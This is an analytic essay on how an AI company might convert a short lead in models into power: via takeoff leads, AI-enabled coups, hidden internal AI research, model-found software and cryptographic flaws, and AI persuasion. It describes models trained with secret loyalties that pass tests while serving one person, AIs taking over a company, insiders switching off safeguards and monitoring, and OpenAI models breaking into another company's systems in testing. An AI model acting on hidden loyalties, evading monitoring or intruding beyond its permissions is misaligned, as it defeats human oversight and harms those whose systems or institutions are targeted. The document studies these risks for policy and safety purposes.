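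He reasoned that for much of history, being 30 years ahead in technology was not enough to conquer everyone else, but that since the Industrial Revolution it probably has been. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead should shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Technology companies quite often have leads of that length. An AI company might hold one for a few years by keeping its ideas secret, because spies would have little time and only one organisation to steal from, whereas during the Industrial Revolution they had decades and a whole economy.

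Critics questioned the 30-year figure because it came from large countries, while an AI company starts out much smaller and would presumably need a longer lead. They also pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States was about 30 years ahead of its opponents in military technology but the war still ended in political defeat.

Kokotajlo found a different mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 300 important ideas that nobody else has, and everyone else discovers 100 a year, the company is three years ahead. If the others speed up tenfold, that lead shrinks to less than four months, and the company would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

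Whether it can get them depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared two projects that hoard everything to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway slip road. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. He then supposed that the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the rest from public research, which is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

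Both parts of the argument can be put into one formula. Let *H* be the number of ideas the leader has hoarded, *R* the number everyone else finds in a year at the old pace, and *s* how many times faster progress has become. The leader is *H*/(*sR*) years ahead and needs to be 30/*s* years ahead. So it has a decisive advantage if:

*H*/(*sR*) ≥ 30/*s*, which simplifies to *H* ≥ 30*R*

On Kokotajlo's assumptions, the leading company needs to be ahead by 30 years' worth of ideas, measured at the pace before the speed-up, however fast the world is moving. A company that is one year ahead when the speed-up begins has a thirtieth of the lead it needs.

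Faster progress does let a company accumulate secret discoveries sooner. If it made 30% of all discoveries, kept every one secret and nobody rediscovered any, it would reach the threshold in about seven years with progress 10 times faster, and in about eight months with progress 100 times faster. These times are too short, because perfect secrecy is unrealistic. But they fit Kokotajlo's revised guess that 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough if one company had that share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

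One commenter suggested that the power to dominate might depend on a lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". Another commenter pointed out that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

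Christiano had accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. A company has to buy chips, energy and other people's inventions, and one that refuses to sell its own technology will have less money for them than its competitors. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", all improved by AI. He usually imagined that AIs had already taken over the company, which is a different danger from the one its human leaders pose. More recently he has favoured openness over hoarding. Lawfare describes a policy roadmap, *AI 2040*, in which he and his co-authors imagine the US and China being highly transparent about AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

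### Doing without other people's cooperation

Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They worry most about leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and think that even established democracies are at risk.

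They describe three mechanisms. First, leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey those leaders rather than the law. Second, someone involved in training could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves that person when it matters. If the model then helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to a model that is very good at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, while the courts, officials and journalists who might stop them have nothing comparable.

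Whether a model has been released matters most for exclusive access, which a general release would largely end. Release would not remove a secret loyalty, and could make the problem worse, because more organisations would come to depend on a model that secretly works for someone else.

The argument applies to models that can replace most of the people a coup needs, and governments and armies still depend on people. But less ambitious abuses need fewer accomplices. Today, a chief executive who wants to spy on a rival has to find several skilled employees willing to break the law, any of whom might report it. With a capable enough model and no safeguards, the same executive might need at most one engineer.

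### Who holds the advantage

Bostrom distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it. Thousands of employees may build a model that a handful of executives direct. Grace adds that a very capable AI gives nobody a strategic advantage if its copies work for many owners, as usually happens when a company sells a technology.

A company acting as a whole has plenty of money and computing power, but its directors, executives and staff have to go along with the plan, and any of them could object. A few executives acting secretly would avoid most of those objections, especially if the company had already limited its best model to a small group, but they would still have to explain where the computing power was going. A lone employee would find this harder, because they would have to hide both their purpose and their use of the chips. If the model were secretly loyal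 to that employee, however, they would not need to find any chips, because the model's ordinary users would be paying to run it.

A government with early access needs less from the model than a company does, because it already has police, an army and the right to tax. It can pay for a secret project out of taxes, so Christiano's point about having to trade applies much less. Bostrom expects large powers that see an intelligence explosion (a runaway improvement of AI by AI) coming to monitor the projects involved or take control of them. Cleo Nardo, in *Model access for third-parties*, thinks it might be good for governments to have the best internal models, but is "a little worried" about their having much better access than the public. Regulators need good models to keep up with companies, but the same models could help a government watch its opponents.

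AI companies' leaders say they share some of these worries. After someone tried to kill him at his home, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "power cannot be too concentrated", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Konwinski believes that many of these leaders are thoughtful people, but argues that good intentions can't replace a system of governance. In Konwinski's view, power has already begun to concentrate, because a few private companies decide who can do research with the best models. Companies can have this kind of control without staging a coup or breaking any law.

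### Growing without being noticed

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), describes a scenario that starts with ordinary commercial decisions. It explains that AI researchers are AI companies' scarcest and most valuable workers, so companies have a strong reason to automate AI research first. The leading company can automate the most, which extends its lead, and the report calls this a "winner takes all" dynamic. That company may then release less so that its competitors don't benefit. If this led to an intelligence explosion inside the company, the company could gain economic and political power that nobody outside detects or limits, and then disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

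Much of the danger in this scenario comes from other people not knowing what is happening. Everyone can see a company grow when it hires 50,000 people, because it needs offices, recruiters and job advertisements. The chips and electricity needed to run 50,000 copies of a model are also hard to hide, but an outsider who sees a new data centre can't tell whether it serves customers or the company itself. Legislators could easily be slow to respond to a change they can't see.

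The scenario is a forecast, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally. The scenario also requires companies to give up sales. One commenter on Nardo's post asked how companies could keep revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. Nardo replied that more customers could adopt the existing models, private demonstrations might satisfy investors, and a government might pay or the company could move into other businesses. These are possible, but each makes secrecy harder. Investors who have seen a demonstration know the model exists, and a new business's customers and competitors will notice how well it is doing.

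### The objection that capability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether having a better model leads to power over other people. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. This is broader than getting one's way against resistance, but they too distinguish power from capability. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that capable systems need not gain dangerous amounts of power, because society can control what those systems are allowed to do.

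They argue that institutions determine how fast a technology changes the economy. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to do so, because people had to invent uses for them and then reorganise their work. This process is always slow in safety-critical fields. Once a task has been automated, its price tends to fall, so the gains from automating it shrink. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

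The main obstacle for an AI company with an exclusive model is lack of time. A few months are not long enough to reorganise an industry, and by the time customers have adopted the company's new product, competitors will probably have one too. Falling prices would also reduce how much of the benefit the company can keep. Its gains would have to come from things it can do quickly and without anyone else's agreement.

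The objection is weaker when the company uses the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but internal use is deployment. The company doesn't have to persuade customers or wait for a regulator. Slow adoption elsewhere might even increase its advantage, since its targets would be defending themselves with older tools.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, emphasised AI that improves itself in his reply to the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. This is convincing for a change in the law, which needs legislators' votes, but less so for a locked computer network, which a better model may be able to get into. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better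 than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, while Alexander sees no reason to think evolution brought people anywhere near the limit on such tasks. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts that institutions slow adoption, but suggests that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

The two sides are closer on concentrated power than they seem. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an AI company so large that its mistakes could bring down civilisation, and call such concentration a bigger problem than AI accidents. They therefore favour decentralisation. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although the most extreme coup scenarios depend on it.

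Slow adoption, if they are right to expect it, offers some protection against those scenarios, because a leader can't replace soldiers and officials with loyal machines until armies and ministries have adopted the machines, and that may take many years. It offers much less protection against a company that uses its own model, on its own chips, to break into other people's computers.

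## Cyber operations

Attackers often break into computers through vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as read private files or take over the machine. When the makers learn of a vulnerability, they can write a correction, called a patch, that protects everyone who installs it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the makers don't yet know about and so have had zero days to fix.

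Someone who finds a zero-day can report it, or keep it secret and use it. In the past, few people had the skill to find one. A company whose model can find thousands could fix its own systems, tell no one, and have unguarded ways into other people's systems.

### How a secret flaw loses its value

The advantage fades because other people look for flaws too. Suppose a company knows of 500 secret flaws, and others find and fix a fifth of the remaining ones every month. The company would have 256 left after three months and 34 after a year. Using a flaw can also get it fixed sooner, since a victim who notices the break-in may work out how it happened.

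The flaws would disappear faster once a rival or the public had an equally good model. Some would remain for a while, because two searchers don't find exactly the same flaws. If a program has ten serious flaws and two companies each find five at random, they will have an average of 2.5 in common. A rival that reported everything it found would remove about half of the first company's stock. The real overlap is probably larger, because similar models are likely to find the same flaws.

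Knowing about an unpatched flaw is usually a short-lived advantage, but the gains from using it can last. After the flaw is patched, an intruder still has any emails they copied and may have left themselves another way into the network.

### What Mythos Preview found

By the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, six weeks after making it available to staff, a small team had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a few that developers had already fixed. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses.

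The search was cheap and took little skill. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, at a few hundred dollars each. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight, and by morning they had a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw).

Anthropic's public Claude Opus 4.6 could find flaws but hardly ever exploit them. Carlini and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take complete control of any. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability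 to develop exploits* (2026) that they worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to combine weaknesses into a complete attack.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do any of this. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, any company that builds a model that is good enough at programming will probably find that it is also good at hacking, even if the company didn't intend this.

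Not all of the thousands of flaws would give an attacker a way in. The FFmpeg flaw would have been hard to exploit, and Mythos Preview failed to build a working attack from another flaw, in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart. The model also assigned most of the severity ratings itself. Anthropic's contractors had checked 198 reports by hand, and their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. That is close agreement, but the 198 reports may not be typical of the rest.

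It is uncertain how long Anthropic was the only company with this ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. The institute reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 before releasing it, so Anthropic was alone in having a model capable of this kind of attack for less than the roughly two months the public had to wait.

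### Who could repair their software first

Anthropic reported flaws to the software's maintainers and also let selected organisations use the model themselves. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose them because their systems make up a very large part of what attackers everywhere can target.

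Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose software often depends on small teams. After using up the free credits, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks when it announced the project.

By early June, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for around 150 more organisations, on conditions that Anthropic set. In October, the company replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. The tiers also cover its newer models and have fewer of the filters that block ordinary customers' requests.

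Maintainers fixed flaws much more slowly than Anthropic found them. By the day of the announcement, they had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Part of the delay came from work that people had to do. Anthropic paid security professionals to check the most serious reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with false alarms, and the maintainers then had to write and test each patch.

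After reporting a flaw to the software's maintainers, Anthropic waits up to 135 days before publishing the details. A flaw reported on 7 April could therefore have stayed secret until 20 August, ten weeks after the release of Claude Fable 5 gave the public a Mythos-level model for most purposes. Flaws still waiting for a human check in April could have stayed secret for longer. Until the details were published, Anthropic knew about weaknesses in other people's software that most users of that software did not.

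Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of its unreleased reports to make its claims easier to check. When it later publishes a report, anyone can compare the text with the fingerprint to confirm that the company had it in April. The fingerprints can't show whether the company knows of other flaws that it never reported.

A patch protects only those who install it. UK officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 and found that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. A company with a better model might not need zero-days to break into poorly maintained systems.

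### The December network tests

After its simulation The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute built a much harder network called Zero Energy and published the first results on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy imitates the internal network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it didn't deliberately leave a route for models to find, as it had in The Last Ones, so a model had to discover a weakness that the designers didn't know about. A security company helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

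The models' only goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they received no help. The table combines figures from Thesis9 and Help Net Security.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model could still fail in future runs, because even if its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run was cut short by a fault unrelated to the model.

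Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons why a real network might be harder to attack. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond. The institute had switched off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. These last features could also have made the attack harder, since a small network has fewer weak points.

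A setup error matters more for interpreting the result, because it gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to reach on their own. They started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, though without any login details. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from inside, but weak evidence that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately.

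Both Astra models were on general release by the time the institute published its results, but the institute had tested them with the cyber safeguards switched off, a form the public could not use. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards. The tests are therefore a fair guide to what OpenAI's staff could have done with the model before its release, provided they could use it without refusals.

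In August, when GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI later placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level, and the institute considers its own results consistent with the rating.

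Tests on real products suggest more modest progress. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the NCSC, said the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that many of those networks are less secure than the simulation.

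### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets computers check who sent them. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

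The announcement shows two companies making discoveries of the same kind within months of each other, even though a mathematical weakness that decades of human study had missed looks like the sort of secret one company might keep to itself. This is evidence against a company having long exclusive access to what its best model finds, at least between these two companies.

One company may still have had an exclusive period. If one made its discovery in August and the other in November, the first would have had three months alone with it. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened because the dates are secret. The companies also didn't make clear whether they had found the same weaknesses. If the weaknesses were different, each company may have been the only one to know about its own until they shared their findings with each other or told the government.

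Today at least two companies and some US officials know about the weaknesses, but no one else does. This resembles the case in which several companies are level with one another but ahead of the public. Each company can check the others' claims and protect itself, but customers, foreign governments and ordinary users can't. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Owners of bitcoin, for example, could not tell whether the mathematics behind its signatures was affected.

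The official warnings did not settle how serious the problem is. On 2 December, three US agencies said jointly that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries a significant threat in its own notice. The two statements may differ partly because they described different things. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the NSA's phrase also covered possible advances in quantum computing. A weakness can also threaten state secrets, which have to stay safe for decades, without putting online shopping at immediate risk.

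Weaknesses in cryptography take longer to repair than most software flaws because no single maker can issue a patch. Everyone who uses the affected mathematics has to replace it. US standards designed to resist quantum computers can take its place, and the companies say that these don't share the weaknesses. But even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. If a weakness let someone read encrypted messages, they could still read any they had recorded before the switch. Nobody has said that these weaknesses allow that, but if they did, a few months of exclusive knowledge could be very valuable for many years.

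### Whether defenders need a head start

Supporters of restricted release argue that the flaws exist even if no one looks for them, and that others will soon have models that can find them. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks in 2025, and the gap has since shrunk. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts it at about four months in mid-2026 and describes this as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act first. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. Once they do, no company will be able to switch off an attacker's access to those abilities.

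When automatic tools for finding software bugs first appeared, people feared that they would help attackers. The tools did help attackers, but they are now an essential part of defence, and Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same path. They are less confident about the transition, when attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly. In April, over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so a general release without good safeguards would have given attackers the means to find many of the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

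The objection is that a private company then decides whose systems are repaired first. All eleven launch partners are American, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. The partners are sensible choices because so many people depend on their software. But nobody outside Anthropic had a say in choosing them, and a hospital in Kenya that runs its own unusual software had no obvious way to be included.

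How much this matters depends on what the partners repair. When someone fixes a flaw in Linux, the patch is free to every user, so it makes little difference who found the flaw. When JPMorganChase fixes its own internal systems, only the bank and its customers benefit. A competing bank without access to the model is no safer, and may even be in more danger, since criminals tend to prefer easier targets. Glasswing's partners were allowed to scan both kinds of software.

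A published patch can also hurt people who are slow to install it, because attackers can learn from it that there was a flaw and roughly where. Mythos Preview could develop working exploits for known flaws that many users had not yet patched. A head start for software makers is therefore most useful when the organisations that run the software also get time and help to update it.

On balance, the evidence supports giving the makers of widely shared software a short head start. The case for letting an AI company choose alone which banks or governments to protect is weaker. Anthropic seems to accept part of this, since it suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and the public sector might be the ideal home for such work. The defensive argument also doesn't require secrecy about who has access or for how long. Most importantly, it justifies using the model only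 to repair software, so it gives a company no reason to keep the model to itself for other work.

### What a company could do, and what companies have done

If the leaders of an AI company wanted to read a regulator's email, they would need a model better than whatever the regulator uses for defence, but not one better than every rival's. A rival with an equally good model would hinder them mainly if it worked for the regulator or had already reported the security flaws they planned to use.

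The cost of computing power would hardly be an obstacle. Even if a real network cost a hundred times as much to break into as Zero Energy, the bill would be $16,800 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Time might not be an obstacle either. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The public release came 22 days later. In that time, one copy working continuously at the median pace could have attacked about 34 networks like Zero Energy, one after another. Spying on a real organisation could take much longer, because the attacker would have to get in and stay in without being noticed.

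The emails would remain useful after the regulator repaired the flaw. They might reveal a planned investigation or something the company could use for blackmail. So cyber operations can meet the first four conditions for turning a temporary advantage into power, at least against a weakly defended target.

The fifth condition, that nobody stops it, is the least tested. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute on the barriers a real attacker would face. The attacker would first have to get past the AI company's safeguards and monitoring, then get into the network and avoid or outpace its security team. The company's own leaders may be able to switch off the safeguards and monitoring, but the other barriers would remain, and no published test shows how well a model can overcome them.

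Releasing a model to the public would not necessarily end the company's advantage. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Better refusals protect the public from criminals, but they also widen the gap in access between outsiders and any insiders who can use the model without those refusals. That gap may last until an equally capable open-weight model appears.

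No AI company is publicly known to have deliberately used a model to break into someone else's systems for its own benefit, although OpenAI models did break into another company's systems during internal testing in July 2026. The companies' known deliberate actions have been mostly defensive. Anthropic's team searched for flaws, reported them and gave other organisations the means to find more. Both companies also told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses, which they could have kept secret.

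This record is reassuring about the flaws that the companies disclosed, but it is weaker evidence about any they did not disclose. Victims of successful spying don't know it has happened, and the best evidence would be the AI company's own records of what its models did. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could stop an employee acting alone, but executives who can impose them could presumably also lift them.

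## Persuasion

Persuasion, unlike hacking, works only if people listen. An AI company could use an unreleased model to write messages or hold conversations that change people's minds, or to plan an election campaign or lobbying effort for people to carry out. It could also shape what its released chatbot tells its existing users.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest trials of persuasive conversation. In these trials, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these ratings with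 those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means people moved by a tenth of the scale on average, not that a tenth of them changed sides.

A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger, shifted them by 10.5. To separate the effects of size and training, the researchers gave open-weight models of many sizes the same post-training. They also tried different instructions and a training method designed for persuasion.

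| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 points |
| A hundred times as much training compute | 3.2 points |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (companies' own models) | 0.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
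| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

Larger models tended to be more persuasive, but OpenAI's new post-training added more persuasiveness than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among models that companies had post-trained, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This method made a small open-weight model (Llama 3.1 8B) at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

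Most of these gains came with a larger number of checkable claims. Models told to argue with facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could, but they also made more mistakes. When the March GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The mistakes seem to have been a side effect, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

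### Newer models against skilled people

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In one experiment, a conversation with a model raised the share of people who supported a pro-immigration policy by 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 14. They attribute this to recent gains in general capability. However, the models also differed in post-training, and Grok 4 was the least persuasive overall despite doing very well on a hard expert exam. Instructing the models to use facts made Claude more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect by almost half, so the best method for one model may be a poor one for another.

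*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes further trials, which ended in May 2026, comparing models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, could choose the issues and prepare, but the models still beat them by 4.6 points. The models beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

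The models normally replied almost instantly, with about 294 words. When the researchers limited them to roughly 50 words and delayed their replies by a minute and a half, they did no better than the coached debaters. Their advantage seems to have come from supplying more information rather than from understanding people better. Listeners were also bad at spotting false claims, so a persuader may lose little by being inaccurate unless someone else checks.

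Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a short conversation with an AI made people 13 to 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The increase was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause, and the instruction that was most effective at changing opinions was the least effective at getting signatures. A company might therefore find it easier to mobilise its supporters than to win over its opponents.

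### How long the effects last

In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 trials, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Models also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but had no detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

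Smaller experiments over shorter periods have had mixed results on whether persuasion lasts. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect faded within a week. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that moral judgements were still different after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants and the two-week result was barely statistically significant.

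Even a short-lived effect can matter if it comes at the right time, such as just before an election. Voters may change their minds back within days, but the winner stays in office, so the gain lasts beyond the exclusive period. Without a deadline like an election, a company would have to keep talking to the same people, and nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

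### What an unreleased model would add

If a company's internal model used ten times as much training compute as the best public one, it would shift people's views by about 1.6 points more, based on the 2025 estimate. That is less than the public model might gain from a better instruction, and the extra effect would probably fade over time. A capability gap of this kind would therefore give the company little political power.

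An undisclosed method of training models to persuade could give a company a larger advantage than an unreleased model. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025 that privileged access to such methods could help powerful actors shape public opinion. A company could keep its method secret while releasing every model it built, so measuring the release lag would not reveal the advantage. But the method might not stay exclusive for long, since the researchers made a small open-weight model much more persuasive. AI companies have far more conversations to learn from than the 56,283 the researchers used, but they would also need a way to measure how each conversation changed someone's opinion, as the researchers did.

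Getting an audience is a bigger obstacle. The trials paid people to take part, and few people will spend 15 minutes arguing about tax policy with a stranger's chatbot unpaid. It is easier to get people to read a message, but in the 2025 trials conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. If a company's secret model moves each person by 15 points and reaches 10,000 people, while a rival's public model moves each person by 12 points and reaches 100,000, the rival's total effect is eight times as large.

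### Foreign influence campaigns

Covert political campaigns give some idea of how much reach matters. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could generate content for such campaigns but did not solve their main problem of getting it in front of people in a credible way. Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 largely support his claim.

One influence operation was Russian and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a fake think tank whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The operators also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. After a Polish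 news report about one event, a member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting that people who professed support for Bandera be banned from entering the country. But the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

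The other campaign, which was Iranian, used ChatGPT to polish articles attributed to seven invented journalists and pitch them to editors. About a dozen real outlets ran almost 100 of the articles. The campaign also posted AI-written comments on social media, but hardly anyone engaged with them. OpenAI rated the articles' impact at level four of six and the comments' at level two, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The operators had the same AI tools for both, so the articles probably had more impact because the outlets already had readers.

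OpenAI rated the Russian campaign at level five, the highest for any operation it had disrupted, so campaigns that use AI can have real effects. It also found that the operators tried to take credit for events they had nothing to do with, which makes their claims of success unreliable. These cases are a limited guide to what an AI company could do, because the operators used a public model and OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches. Outsiders might never hear of a campaign that a company ran with its own internal model.

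### Elections and lobbying

The US elections of November 2026 were an opportunity for people in the AI industry to use their money and expertise. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, supported candidates who wanted light national regulation. Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, supported stricter oversight.

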